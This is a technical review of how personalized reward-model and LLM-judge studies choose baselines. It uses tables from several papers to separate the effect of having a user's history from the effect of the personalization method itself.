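
Ryan and colleagues test both an uninformed baseline and an approximately informed one. They order each test user's conversations by time, make the first 70% available for personalization and reserve the last 30% for testing. The uninformed baseline, the Default judge, is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about them and picks one. The approximately informed baseline, the Memory judge, does the same after reading notes that a model wrote about the user's earlier conversations. In place of these notes, SynthesizeMe adds its persona and selected past choices.

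With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Chatbot Arena, Default scored 53.70%, Memory 58.10% and the full method 61.62%. The total gain of 7.92 points therefore splits into an information effect of 4.40 and a method effect of 3.52. The same calculation is possible for the other model sizes and for PRISM:

| Dataset and Llama size | Default | Memory | SynthesizeMe | Information effect | Method effect |
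|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3B | 54.23 | 52.29 | 54.75 | −1.94 | 2.46 |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 53.70 | 58.10 | 61.62 | 4.40 | 3.52 |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 56.69 | 57.57 | 61.97 | 0.88 | 4.40 |
| PRISM, 3B | 51.65 | 50.86 | 52.09 | −0.79 | 1.23 |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.80 | 54.17 | 55.24 | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.35 | 54.20 | 56.99 | −0.15 | 2.79 |

The 95% interval on each score is about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM, so most of these effects could be noise. The Chatbot Arena percentages are consistent with a test set of only 284 pairs, each judged in both orders. If so, the method effect of 3.52 points amounts to ten pairs. The clearest method effect is 2.79 points, on PRISM with the largest model. The method effect is positive in all six rows, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rows for each dataset share the same test pairs and are not independent.

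The paper's main claim for SynthesizeMe as a prompt already rests on a comparison with an informed baseline. Its abstract reports an improvement of 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, which matches SynthesizeMe's lead over Memory with the 70B model. The lead over Default was 5.28 points. However, when Ryan and colleagues went on to test Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, they compared SynthesizeMe only with the Default judge. SynthesizeMe won 12 of those 14 comparisons, but these wins combine the effect of having information about the user with the effect of the method itself.

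The information effects in the table are probably too low, because Memory may be a weak way to use a history. Its judge reads notes instead of the user's actual choices, and if the notes omit which answer the user preferred, they lose the most useful part. A variant of SynthesizeMe with selected past choices and no persona is closer to a plain in-context baseline. With the 70B model, it scored 61.97% on Chatbot Arena, the same as the full method, and 57.76% on PRISM, slightly higher than the full method. If this variant were the informed baseline, the method effect would be zero on Chatbot Arena and −0.77 on PRISM. This slightly understates the method effect, because the variant searches for the examples that best predict the user's other choices, and that search is part of the method. A baseline that included all the earlier choices would help show how much the search adds.

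The 8B result also depends on other people's data. Ryan and colleagues used the 70B model and the choices of PRISM's training users to improve the instructions for writing personas, then gave those instructions to the smaller models. Without them, the full method with the 8B model scored 57.92% on Chatbot Arena, slightly below Memory. The method's entire 3.52-point effect at this size therefore depends on the improved instructions. Memory's note-writing instructions had no such tuning.

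PRISM can also be used to compare different kinds of side information. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. With the 70B model, the best version of SynthesizeMe scored 3.87 points higher than a judge given the user's demographics. With the 3B model, the judge given demographics did better, scoring 54.95%, while no version of SynthesizeMe scored above 52.21%. Small models may be better at using a few facts about a person than at inferring their taste from examples.

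### When the baseline has more training data

In the same experiments, there was also a large difference in the other direction. With the 8B model, the global reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained scored 68.31% on Chatbot Arena, almost 7 points above SynthesizeMe's best prompt. On PRISM it scored 64.29%, while the three existing personalized reward models they tested scored 58.23% (VPL), 56.48% (GPO, which predicts new choices from a set of earlier ones) and 54.23% (PAL).

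The global model learned from all 23,025 Chatbot Arena training entries, while the personalized models learned from the filtered benchmark, which has only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena. At the benchmark's average of about ten pairs per user, that is around 235 pairs, about a hundredth as many. The difference is smaller on PRISM, where the global model had 43,532 entries and the personalized models had roughly 6,500. Because the global model had so much more data, these scores don't show that personalization is useless.

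The pool also included the test users' context pairs without their names. The model could learn something from them about the topics test users ask about and the kinds of answers they choose, but it could not connect those choices to a person at test time. By the benchmark's split, the context pairs come to about 660 on Chatbot Arena, or 3% of the pool, which is unlikely to explain the global model's lead of more than 11 points over GPO, VPL and PAL. On PRISM the share is closer to 14%, and users often gave several preferences on the same topic, so the overlap might matter more. Ryan and colleagues attribute the global model's success to its thousands of examples from the same source as the test, which seems right.

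SynthesizeMe also compares reward models trained on the same large datasets. The personalized models' input included a SynthesizeMe persona for each user with enough data, and sometimes selected past choices as well. Compared with the global model, their scores changed by between −2.46 and +1.41 points across the two datasets and three model sizes, all within the intervals. The global model's input had no such user information, so these changes combine any effect of the added information with any effect of the method, and the combined effect was close to zero.

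This is the paper's most discouraging result for personalized reward models, but the evidence is limited. Fewer than a fifth of the Chatbot Arena training entries included a persona, so the model had relatively few examples from which to learn how to use one. The test set is also too small to detect a gain of two or three points.

Outsiders cannot check some differences in training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.13% on Chatbot Arena as a Default judge and 66.37% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned recent Gemini models on this public dataset. If so, the Default judge, which was given no information about the user, might have already learned from the choices it had to predict.

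### Equal numbers of answers

Methods that question the user raise the issue of whether the baselines get answers too. PReF's baseline got none, but one of UserAlign's did.

UserAlign starts with one question, such as what to cook for dinner, and a pool of 20 written answers or 40 images. It converts each answer y to question x into a list of features φ(x, y) and assumes that the user scores answers by θ·φ(x, y), where θ is an unknown list of weights. At each step, it estimates θ and finds the answer with the highest score. It then finds the answer that could outscore this one by the most under any θ still consistent with the user's choices, and the user compares the two. UserAlign treats the choice as free of error and discards every θ that would have ranked the pair the other way. It can stop when no other answer could outscore the current best by more than a small margin.

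The informed baseline, IIDBest, uses the same number of questions but picks each pair at random, then estimates θ from the choices and returns the top answer. Random uses no questions and returns a random answer from the pool. The simulated tests also include an oracle with knowledge of the user.

Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people online, some of whom followed their own taste while others played an assigned persona. Participants compared each system's final pick with the generative model's default answer, which used no user data. The table lists the win rates after the larger number of questions.

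| Task | Questions | Random | IIDBest | UserAlign | Information effect | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 32.9 | 9.1 |
| Food, persona | 10 | 44.2 | 78.3 | 89.2 | 34.1 | 10.9 |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| Images, persona | 20 | 46.9 | 81.5 | 90.0 | 34.6 | 8.5 |

Between 76% and 92% of UserAlign's lead over Random is an information effect. Random is a rather weak baseline, since its picks lost to the default answer more often than they won. The information effect for food and people's own taste is 26.7 points when measured from 50%, which is what the default answer would score against itself, and this is still about three times the method effect.

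The standard errors on the informed systems' win rates are between 2.7 and 3.9 points, so UserAlign's advantage over IIDBest with a persona is fairly convincing for food and borderline for images. With people's own taste, which is the condition closest to normal use, the advantage is borderline for food and absent for images.

The method effect can also be measured in questions saved. For food and people's own taste, UserAlign won 79.2% of comparisons after five questions, slightly more than IIDBest after ten. Poddar and colleagues also found that, in simulated control tasks, VPL needed about half as many questions when it chose them for their expected information rather than at random. For a method that has to interrupt people, halving the number of questions may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

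The same number of answers can give a method more or less information, since a well-chosen question reveals more than a random one. This difference doesn't make the comparison unfair, because choosing the questions is what UserAlign contributes and the user's effort is the same in both cases.

UserAlign probably gained much more from its information about users than a typical personalized chatbot would. Participants compared answers to the same question the systems then answered, and UserAlign's final pick was probably often one they had already chosen. In the PReF trial, participants made choices on other prompts, so PReF had to infer their more general preferences. UserAlign also has to learn a user's preferences again for each new question, which is reasonable for a picture someone cares about but tiresome for everyday requests.

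### A "non-personalized" baseline that reads the history

Unusually, the baseline in Chameleon's experiments has more information than its name suggests. Chameleon selects up to ten of a user's past items and prompts a language model to describe the user's preferences and a neutral style, then to write answers that fit each description. It finds directions in the model's activations that correspond to the personal and neutral answers. When the model generates new answers, Chameleon strengthens the personal direction and removes the neutral one.

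Zhang and colleagues list their first baseline as "non-personalized", but its prompt includes the same selected history and lacks only the descriptions. Later in the paper, they more accurately describe the same models as using "prompt-based personalization". On film tagging with the Mistral language model, this baseline scored 19.8% and Chameleon scored 39.6%. The method effect is therefore 19.8 points, but the information effect is unknown because every baseline had the history. Readers who relied on the "non-personalized" label would attribute some of the method effect to the user's data, which is the opposite of the usual mistake.

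It is unclear how much of Chameleon's 19.8-point gain in film tagging comes from personalization. Chameleon combined the synthetic answers of 100 users to find shared directions, and its performance improved as the group grew from one user to 100. It scored 36.3% on new users, whom the paper describes as having no history. If these users are comparable to the original ones, most of the gain remains without any data about the person, and the edit may mainly improve film tagging in general. Results for product ratings point the same way but less strongly. The average error was 0.497 for the informed baseline, 0.442 for Chameleon on new users and 0.407 for Chameleon on users with a history.

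Zhang and colleagues also compared Chameleon with two methods that require training, giving each the same amount of time. Chameleon did better, but the two trained methods were slower and could process fewer examples in that time. This is a sensible test for an operator who has to personalize quickly, though it does not show which method would do better with the same examples.

### Why researchers use uninformed baselines

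Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a global reward model because widely deployed RLHF systems typically use one. Their main claim is that a single reward function cannot fit people who want opposite things, so a system with one is the right baseline. They also state that VPL needs several preference pairs from the same person. Developers who collect labels in batches often already know which pairs came from the same person but discard that information when they pool the data. The comparison with a global model shows how much performance they lose by discarding it.

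Pădurean and colleagues measured win rates against the default answer, which shows what a user gains by answering the questions at all. A comparison with IIDBest alone cannot show this, because users answer questions under IIDBest too. Their experiments and those of Ryan and colleagues include both kinds of baseline, so running the extra one is evidently feasible, at least when the systems are prompts or small regressions.

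Comparing a personalized method with a baseline that has no user data isolates the value of personalizing only if the two systems are otherwise similar. Lee and colleagues interpret their method's lead over a global reward model as evidence for modeling individual users. But on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, the same global model beat VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF overall, although all four had data about the user. The lead of Lee and colleagues' method may therefore come as much from how it learns as from the user data it receives.

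## Giving the baseline the same individual history

The comparison by Lee and colleagues lacks a plain model given the same choices as the personalized methods. Other researchers have tested such a baseline, and their results vary widely. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model with eight of the user's past choices in its prompt did better than every personalized reward model. In others, models with similar prompts did little better than guessing. The outcome seems to depend on the task and on how well the researchers adapted the baseline to the user's history.

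### Ways to pass on a history

The simplest way to give the baseline the same history is to copy the user's past choices into its prompt. This preserves every detail if the history fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The operator pays to process the whole history again for every request, and the model has to infer what the choices have in common.

Retrieving only the choices most similar to the current question suits tastes that depend on the topic. But a user who dislikes bullet points will show it in choices about cooking as much as in choices about taxes, so a search by topic may miss the clearest examples.

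A written summary is shorter still, and the user can read and correct it. However, its writer has to guess the reasons behind the user's choices, and the model cannot recover details the summary omits. Sorensen and colleagues found that their value profiles lost information this way on every large dataset.

A planner is a language model that starts from the current question and reads the user's history to list what the user would probably want from this particular answer. A second model uses this list to write or score the answer. The list is easy for the second model to use, but the result depends on the planner's guesses being right.

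The history can also train a reward model for that user alone, which removes the need to include the history in the prompt. But a few dozen choices are very little training data, and a separate model learns nothing from other users who may share most of this person's tastes.

Any of these would satisfy information parity, but they can lead to very different scores.

### Predicting the titles that researchers chose

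Rezk and colleagues built a dataset called Pref-LaMP to test whether personalized reward models improve what a language model writes. It contains abstracts of research papers, each paired with two titles. The preferred title is the author's own, and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. (The researchers first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could recognize them.) At test time, a system writes a title for a new abstract. The title's ROUGE-1 score measures its word overlap with the author's title, so the experiment doesn't need a judge.

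Rezk and colleagues trained the personalized reward models on about 49 pairs from each of 485 authors. They split a similar number of pairs from each of another 126 authors into context sets and test items. Each reward model was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and it steered a Qwen2.5 model of the same size or larger through reward-guided decoding. The methods included LoRe, PReF, VPL and a simple design with a small network for each user. The in-context baseline had no extra training and read eight of the author's pairs, which were either random or the most similar to the new abstract.

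The table gives the average ROUGE-1 scores for four sizes of the model that writes the titles.

| System | Author's history? | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model (zero-shot) | No | 40.32 | 43.83 | 44.86 | 45.46 |
| Global reward model | No | 41.37 | 45.47 | 45.14 | 45.96 |
| PReF | Yes | 40.88 | 45.30 | 44.99 | 45.82 |
| LoRe | Yes | 41.40 | 45.47 | 45.14 | 45.97 |
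| In-context, random pairs | Yes | 38.17 | 43.09 | 45.63 | 47.42 |
| In-context, retrieved pairs | Yes | 39.95 | 43.96 | 46.82 | 48.90 |

With the 7B model, LoRe scored 0.51 points higher than the unguided model, and the global reward model, which has no information about the author, scored 0.50 points higher. LoRe's gain is therefore not evidence of personalization. LoRe and the global reward model stay within 0.03 points of each other at every model size, which suggests that the rewards hardly changed the titles. The small gain over the unguided model may even come from the decoding procedure.

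The in-context baseline with retrieval gained 3.44 points. If it serves as the informed baseline, the information effect is 3.44 and LoRe's method effect is −2.93. LoRe had more data, since its reward model had trained on 485 other authors and could use the new author's whole context set. But LoRe processed that data with a 0.5B model, while the in-context baseline processed the pairs with a model 14 times as large. Some of the 2.93-point deficit may be due to this difference in size.

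It is also unclear how much of the 3.44 points comes from information about the author. Eight examples show the model what a research title looks like, including its usual length and whether it has a colon, and another researcher's titles would show much the same. Retrieval also favors the author's papers on closely related topics, whose titles probably share technical terms with the right answer. The study has no control arm with pairs from other authors, retrieved in the same way. If that arm also gained about 3 points, the model would mainly be learning the task from the examples. Rezk and colleagues recommend in-context learning to practitioners, and that advice holds either way because the author's own examples did help, but the size of the information effect depends on how the control performs.

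With the two smaller models, the in-context baseline did worse than the reward-guided systems. Random pairs lowered the 0.5B model's ROUGE-1 score by 2.15 points, and retrieved pairs lowered it by 0.37. On ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, retrieved pairs helped at every size, by 0.85 points at 0.5B and 4.58 at 7B. Someone who tested only the small models would have found a method effect of about 1.5 ROUGE-1 points for LoRe, but the global reward model scored the same, so the user data did not produce that effect.

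Ranking Pref-LaMP's pairs of titles is a weaker test of personalization than generating titles. A model can often identify which of two titles belongs to an abstract without any information about the author, and the global reward model ranked 85% of pairs correctly. Higher ranking accuracy also did not predict better generated titles. One version of LoRe matched the global model's 85%, but its titles averaged only 41.07 with the 7B model and varied widely between training runs. PReF ranked pairs at close to chance, yet its titles were about as good as the global model's.

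Some earlier researchers evaluated guided decoding by letting the reward model that guides the writing also judge the result, a common method that would have hidden all this. When Rezk and colleagues did the same with the 7B model, the global reward model scored the guided text above the unguided model's 99.9% of the time, for a gain of half a ROUGE point. GenARM, a global reward model designed to score text token by token, did so 99.8% of the time, although its titles were slightly worse than the unguided model's. LoRe's figure was 73.7%. Decoding searches for text that the reward model scores highly, so a high score from the same model is almost guaranteed.

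### The same methods on PRISM and Reddit summaries

Rezk and colleagues also ran most of these methods on PRISM, though without an in-context arm. Every reward model could learn from the same roughly 27,000 choices by 1,232 people, and the test used 139 other people. This helps address a problem in the PRISM comparison by Ryan and colleagues, where the global reward model had far more training data than the personalized ones.

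On the full test set, the global model predicted 64.51% of choices, PReF 62.73%, PAL 62.51% and VPL 60.31%. PReF, the best personalized method, trails the global model by 1.8 points, compared with 6 points in the earlier experiment. The extra data probably explains much of the global model's earlier lead, but not all of it. The paper's main PRISM results are higher, at 77.94% for the global model and 74.34% for PReF, but they use only one test item per user. The global model's 13-point drop is larger than chance would explain with 139 items, so the selected items were probably easier than the rest.

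These scores may understate how well PReF can perform. Its training method works best when many people judge the same pair of answers, and in PRISM almost no two people judge the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues had therefore simulated the choices in PRISM, with GPT-4o-mini playing 50 users for each pair. Rezk and colleagues used the real choices and had to modify PReF to score single answers. Their result is evidence about PReF on sparse real data, which is what most operators have.

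LoRe, a personalized method, clearly succeeded on TLDR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset had 10 training users with about 2,100 choices each and 31 new users with 100 each. LoRe predicted 82.6% of the new users' choices, and the global reward model predicted 73.7%. Rezk and colleagues then scored both summaries in each pair with the total that guides decoding. The preferred summary scored higher 81% of the time with LoRe, about 60% with the global reward model, and 62% to 65% with the language model alone.

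This large gain comes from user data and a personalization method together. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in TLDR as simple and binary, so a rule that sorts each user into one of two groups might do as well as LoRe, and a hundred choices should be plenty to sort a user. The TLDR results include neither such a rule nor an in-context baseline, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the method.

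### Test-time training against trained baselines

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion about in-context learning. They propose P-TTT, a reward model that stores a user's choices by changing some of its weights while it runs. Every system they compare that uses a history receives the same number of past pairs, and the in-context baseline gets the same training as P-TTT.

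P-TTT works as follows. The model processes each past prompt with the chosen answer and again with the rejected one. At the last token, it records the internal activations, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. It then updates a weight matrix W:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is a step size and v is a direction that the model associates with high reward. In a model with one such layer, the update changes the score of a new answer with activations k by

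η (u · v) Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k

where u is the list of weights that turns the model's final state into a score. With u · v positive, an answer gains if it resembles the answers the user chose more than the ones the user rejected. If someone swaps all the labels, the adjustment changes sign and keeps its size. Each update is one step of gradient descent, with a gradient that a formula gives directly. The model therefore needs no backpropagation (the slow backward pass of ordinary training) at test time, and the past pairs no longer take up space in the prompt.

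The tests used simulated users and four past pairs. UF-P-2 has the helpfulness and honesty users from Poddar and colleagues, and UF-P-4 adds two more types. Each user in PersonalLLM is a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The baselines include PLUS, which learns to write a summary of the user's preferences, and MRM, which fine-tunes a few weights for each user, starting from values trained for quick adaptation. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, with the in-context model as the informed baseline.

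| Dataset and model | No history | In-context | Summary (PLUS) | Per-user tuning (MRM) | P-TTT | Information effect | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, Qwen 0.5B | 49.88 | 53.33 | 51.76 | 69.55 | 75.40 | 3.45 | 22.07 |
| UF-P-2, Llama 1B | 49.92 | 51.88 | 51.36 | 70.71 | 74.48 | 1.96 | 22.60 |
| UF-P-4, Qwen 0.5B | 58.35 | 60.46 | 58.86 | 59.40 | 64.00 | 2.11 | 3.54 |
| UF-P-4, Llama 1B | 58.47 | 60.08 | 58.67 | 62.29 | 64.60 | 1.61 | 4.52 |
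| PersonalLLM, Qwen 0.5B | 48.83 | 51.05 | 50.65 | 58.23 | 61.27 | 2.22 | 10.22 |
| PersonalLLM, Llama 1B | 49.97 | 56.02 | 50.80 | 57.40 | 62.50 | 6.05 | 6.48 |

By this calculation, nearly all of P-TTT's gain on UF-P-2 is a method effect. But the in-context model used the information poorly. In training, the Qwen version got 97% of UF-P-2 items right with the past pairs in its prompt and 48% without them. On new items, it got 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect it relied on superficial cues, such as which questions appear in the history. Each training item came with its own random draw of four pairs, so the model may have memorized which answer went with which draw.

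They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the history, in cases where the swap implied that the user would now prefer the other answer. The in-context models changed a previously correct prediction only 14% of the time on average, while P-TTT did so 78% of the time. The in-context models evidently used the history but were little affected by which answers the user had picked.

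On UF-P-2, MRM with four past choices scored almost 20 points above the model without a history, so four choices are worth much more than 3.45 points. Measured against MRM, P-TTT's advantage on UF-P-2 shrinks from 22 points to 5.85 with Qwen and 3.77 with Llama, which are still solid gains over a strong competitor.

VPL's tests omitted a simple baseline, a table that identifies the user's type from a past choice. This baseline would probably also work on UF-P-2, because all the past choices come from one pool of 100 pairs. Wang and colleagues did not run it, so it is unclear whether P-TTT would beat it.

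### Why the in-context baseline wins in one experiment and loses in another

Model size is part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues used models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Rezk and colleagues found that the in-context baseline also lost at 0.5 and 1.5 billion, so the two papers agree about small models more than their conclusions suggest.

Size cannot be the only reason, because larger models have failed too. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the user's three most similar past choices into the prompt of Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy was between 48% and 51% on three datasets.

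*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested two much larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Its simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as length or share of adverbs. With ten of a user's choices in the prompt, both models predicted further choices at close to chance. A reward model without user data scored 62.6%. The paper's own method, which has the same weighted-sum structure as PReF and LoRe, scored 70.5% with ten choices.

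Barreto and colleagues suggest that the language models did not use the examples and instead applied their own standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs. To check this, they simulated a user who always prefers the more helpful answer. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten.

The prompt could also explain this result. It instructed the models to act as "an impartial judge" and to be "as objective as possible", and it presented the past ratings as examples to help them understand the task. It did not mention that one person had made those ratings or that the aim was to predict that person's taste. A model that followed these instructions would disregard the user's quirks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o also date from 2024, and newer models might infer the purpose of the examples. Barreto and colleagues therefore showed only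 that this prompt failed, not that in-context learning did.

However, a clearer prompt may not be enough. Wang and colleagues added a paragraph to their in-context baseline that explained the labels and asked the model to reward whatever the user had favored. Accuracy rose from 53.33% to 53.97% on UF-P-2 and fell from 60.46% to 58.80% on UF-P-4. The baseline was a trained 0.5B model, so the result may not carry over to a large model used without training.

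Training may also have hurt the baseline of Wang and colleagues. The in-context model of Rezk and colleagues had no task-specific training, so it had no chance to memorize answers. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the model of Wang and colleagues trained on thousands of items from only two or four simulated users, and it scored 97% on the UF-P-2 training items, a clear sign of overfitting. Adding users may not be enough to fix this, since PersonalLLM had 100 training users and their in-context model still gained only 2 to 6 points. Drawing a new sample of past choices each time an item appears would make memorizing harder.

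The type of task probably matters most. A model can write better titles by imitating the examples in its prompt, even if it ignores which title the author preferred. To predict a choice between two answers, it has to work out what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones and apply that to a new pair. The swapped-label results show that small models are bad at this. But the in-context baseline of Rezk and colleagues was also decent at ranking titles, and the past choices that Ryan and colleagues selected for a 70B Llama model improved its predictions for real users by several points. None of these published experiments varies the task while keeping the model and the users fixed.

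Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also give a theoretical reason for caution about in-context learning from choices, though only for a very simple model, a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. This model compares a new pair of answers with each past pair and averages the similarities, counting each one as positive or negative according to the user's choice. They prove that for some users its predicted probabilities remain wrong even after unlimited choices, because no fixed way of measuring similarity can recover every user's preferences from such an average.

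P-TTT's adjustment is also a sum of similarities to past choices, so the theorem gives no obvious reason to prefer it to in-context learning. A method can also rank two answers correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Sun and colleagues propose fixing the problem by recording how long the user took to decide, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times are additional side information, so a fair baseline for that method would need them too.

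### A reward model for each user

Dong and colleagues gave the history to a baseline as training data instead of as text. They compared eight reward models on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences, for example about how much expertise an answer should assume. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. TL;DR contains the choices of the five people who labelled the most Reddit summaries.

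Two of the eight methods are simple informed baselines. One is a single model given a user ID before each prompt, and the other is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that person's choices. Personalized RM, the most successful personalized method, learns a vector for each user and a model that all users share. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest training sets, with the separate models as the informed baseline.

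| Dataset and training samples | No user data | User ID in prompt | Separate models | Personalized RM | Information effect | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, 1,000 | 50 | 51 | 74 | 55 | 24 | −19 |
| P-SOUPS, 50,000 | 49 | 50 | 80 | 86 | 31 | 6 |
| Personal-LLM, 1,000 | 68 | 71 | 74 | 74 | 6 | 0 |
| Personal-LLM, 100,000 | 74 | 72 | 86 | 88 | 12 | 2 |
| TL;DR, 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 56 | 57 | −3 | 1 |
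| TL;DR, 35,000 | 64 | 61 | 62 | 68 | −2 | 6 |

With plenty of data, most of the gain on the two simulated datasets comes from having the user data, and Personalized RM adds between 2 and 6 points by sharing what it learns across users. Dong and colleagues therefore call the separate models a strong baseline. TL;DR is the only dataset with real people. Its five labellers mostly agree with one another, so there was little to gain from user data, and neither simple baseline gained anything from it with the largest training set. Personalized RM still improved on the model without user data by 4 points.

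The choice of informed baseline greatly changes the result on P-SOUPS. The model with the user ID in its prompt had the same training data as the separate models and was also told which user had made each choice, but it scored 50% and they scored 80%. Personalized RM would have a method effect of 36 points against the user-ID model, instead of 6 against the separate models. The user's identity therefore provided usable information for the separate models but almost none for the user-ID model.

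Average accuracy also hides a difference between users. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM disagrees with the majority about two thirds of the time. The model without user data predicted 35% of this user's choices, Personalized RM predicted 57%, and the user's own separate model predicted 71%. Sharing with other users lowered accuracy for this person, even though Personalized RM had the better average.

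Separate models have a practical weakness because few people will ever make thousands of choices. For new users with only 30 to 300 choices, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the general reward model on each person's data. It scored between 71% and 73% on Personal-LLM, slightly below the 74% it scored without fine-tuning. GPO scored 83% with 30 choices and 85% with 100, as good as separate models trained on the full data. GPO's advantage is plausible because it is trained to predict from a few examples.

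However, the fine-tuned baseline had little chance to compete because it was trained for only one pass over the new user's choices. For existing users with 1,000 samples, Dong and colleagues had tried up to 100 passes and kept the best setting. A similar search for new users might have improved the baseline, or it might have shown that 30 choices are too few to fine-tune on.

### Equal access and equal use

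A reward model can also fail to use a history because the history is in the wrong form. In Personalized RewardBench, raw profiles made ordinary reward models perform worse, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in form.

The way the benchmark was built makes such losses more likely. Each of its 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society came with a list of points that the person who asked wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover these points and one to avoid them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of almost 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes and the second kind about 1.5.

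Even without the profile, Gemini 3 Flash identified the right answer for 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally prefer. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. On questions about society, for example, raters scored their helpfulness at 4.30, compared with 4.97 for the chosen answers. Because the model is already this accurate without the profile, a confusing profile can lower its accuracy more than if it were guessing.

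A planner could avoid the mismatch by turning the profile into a short list of criteria, which resembles the instructions that reward models and language-model judges already handle. This would probably work especially well on Personalized RewardBench, because a hidden list of criteria determines which answer is correct there. The planner's task would be harder on a dataset of people's free choices, which has no such list. Any gain from the planner is part of the method effect, as with a written persona.

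Barreto and colleagues used a baseline for which the form of the input was no problem: the reward model without user data, with its final layer refitted to each user's ten choices. Refitting raised its score by only 0.3 points, to 62.9%, while their own method gained 7.9 points from the same ten choices. The difference probably comes from the earlier training. The training data for their method identified which of the 60 raters had made each choice, so the method could learn the properties on which people disagree. The baseline was trained on the same choices without the raters' identities, and its internal features mostly reflected average taste. The refitted layer also had 1,024 weights to estimate from ten choices, compared with 32 for their method. With only five choices, even their method fell to 58.9%, lower than the reward model without any user data.

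An informed baseline therefore needs as much tuning for its input as the method under test. A prompt should state that the examples come from one person and that the task is to predict that person's choices, and researchers should try different numbers of examples and ways of selecting them. For a separate reward model, they should tune the amount of training at each history size. They can make these decisions using users who appear in neither the training data nor the test, then report the best simple baseline.

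Researchers can also check whether a baseline uses the history at all by swapping the labels, which is easy when the users are simulated. When Wang and colleagues did this, their in-context model kept its original prediction 86% of the time. It was therefore close to an uninformed baseline for estimating a method effect, even though the user's choices were in its prompt.

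## Giving the baseline the same group information

Some methods adapt a model to a group, such as a country or a political camp, rather than to one person. A prompt may name the group ("lives in the Northeast"), describe what its members value, or list answers that members gave. If the baseline gets only the name and the method gets the answers, they are far from information parity, even though both have group information.

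In the earlier example with two groups, a lookup table could return the right answer from the group label alone, but only because someone had filled it in with data on what each group wants. A language model given only a group's name has to rely on what it learned about that group in training. That training probably covered how American conservatives answer survey questions much better than how Zimbabweans feel about office politics. A sample of a group's real answers can fill such gaps and correct stereotypes the model has learned.

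The value of a group label also depends on whether the task is to predict individuals' answers or each group's most common answer. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group say yes to a question. The label explains 1% of the variance in individuals' answers and raises the best possible accuracy in predicting them from 50% to 55%. If the task is to predict each group's most common answer, the label raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

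### Value profiles against group names

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 groups of Americans by their values and uses the descriptions to predict how each group answers the OpinionQA survey. The groups are defined by eight attributes, including region, party, race and religion.

They build each description from a 5% sample of the survey data. For a question in the sample, pᵢ is the share of the group that chose answer rᵢ, and I_v(rᵢ) is how strongly that answer expresses a value v, such as benevolence, on a scale from −10 to 10. The group's score for the value on that question is the weighted average

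Σᵢ pᵢ I_v(rᵢ)

Kim and colleagues then give more weight to answers whose wording is close to the value, average over the questions and normalize the result. They use a prompt based on this profile to steer the model, which has to pick the group's most common answer to questions outside the sample. The main baseline, the default prompt, contains only the group attribute.

| Model | Group name (%) | Value profile (%) | Difference |
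|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32B | 56.6 | 59.1 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 51.2 | 55.7 | 4.5 |
| GLM-4, 32B | 56.8 | 59.1 | 2.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that the differences are highly significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the profile contains information from thousands of people's real answers that the group name lacks. Each difference therefore combines the value of the 5% sample with the value of turning it into a profile.

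The missing comparison is a plain model with the same 5% of answers in its prompt, perhaps as a list of questions with the percentage of the group that chose each answer. If Qwen3 reached 59% this way, the profiles would have no method effect. This baseline might score well, because Sorensen and colleagues found that individuals' raw ratings were more useful than value profiles on every large dataset. But a 5% sample of a big survey is much longer than the 32 ratings they used, so the baseline might need a search step to find the most relevant questions. Another sensible competitor would be Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which was designed in 2023 to predict a group's preferences from a few of its answers and did well with short histories in the tests of Dong and colleagues.

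The other baseline, Modular Pluralism, steers the model with separately trained models of different communities. It does not get the 5% sample either, and it scored 8 to 17 points below the prompt that just names the group, so beating it is weak evidence for the profiles.

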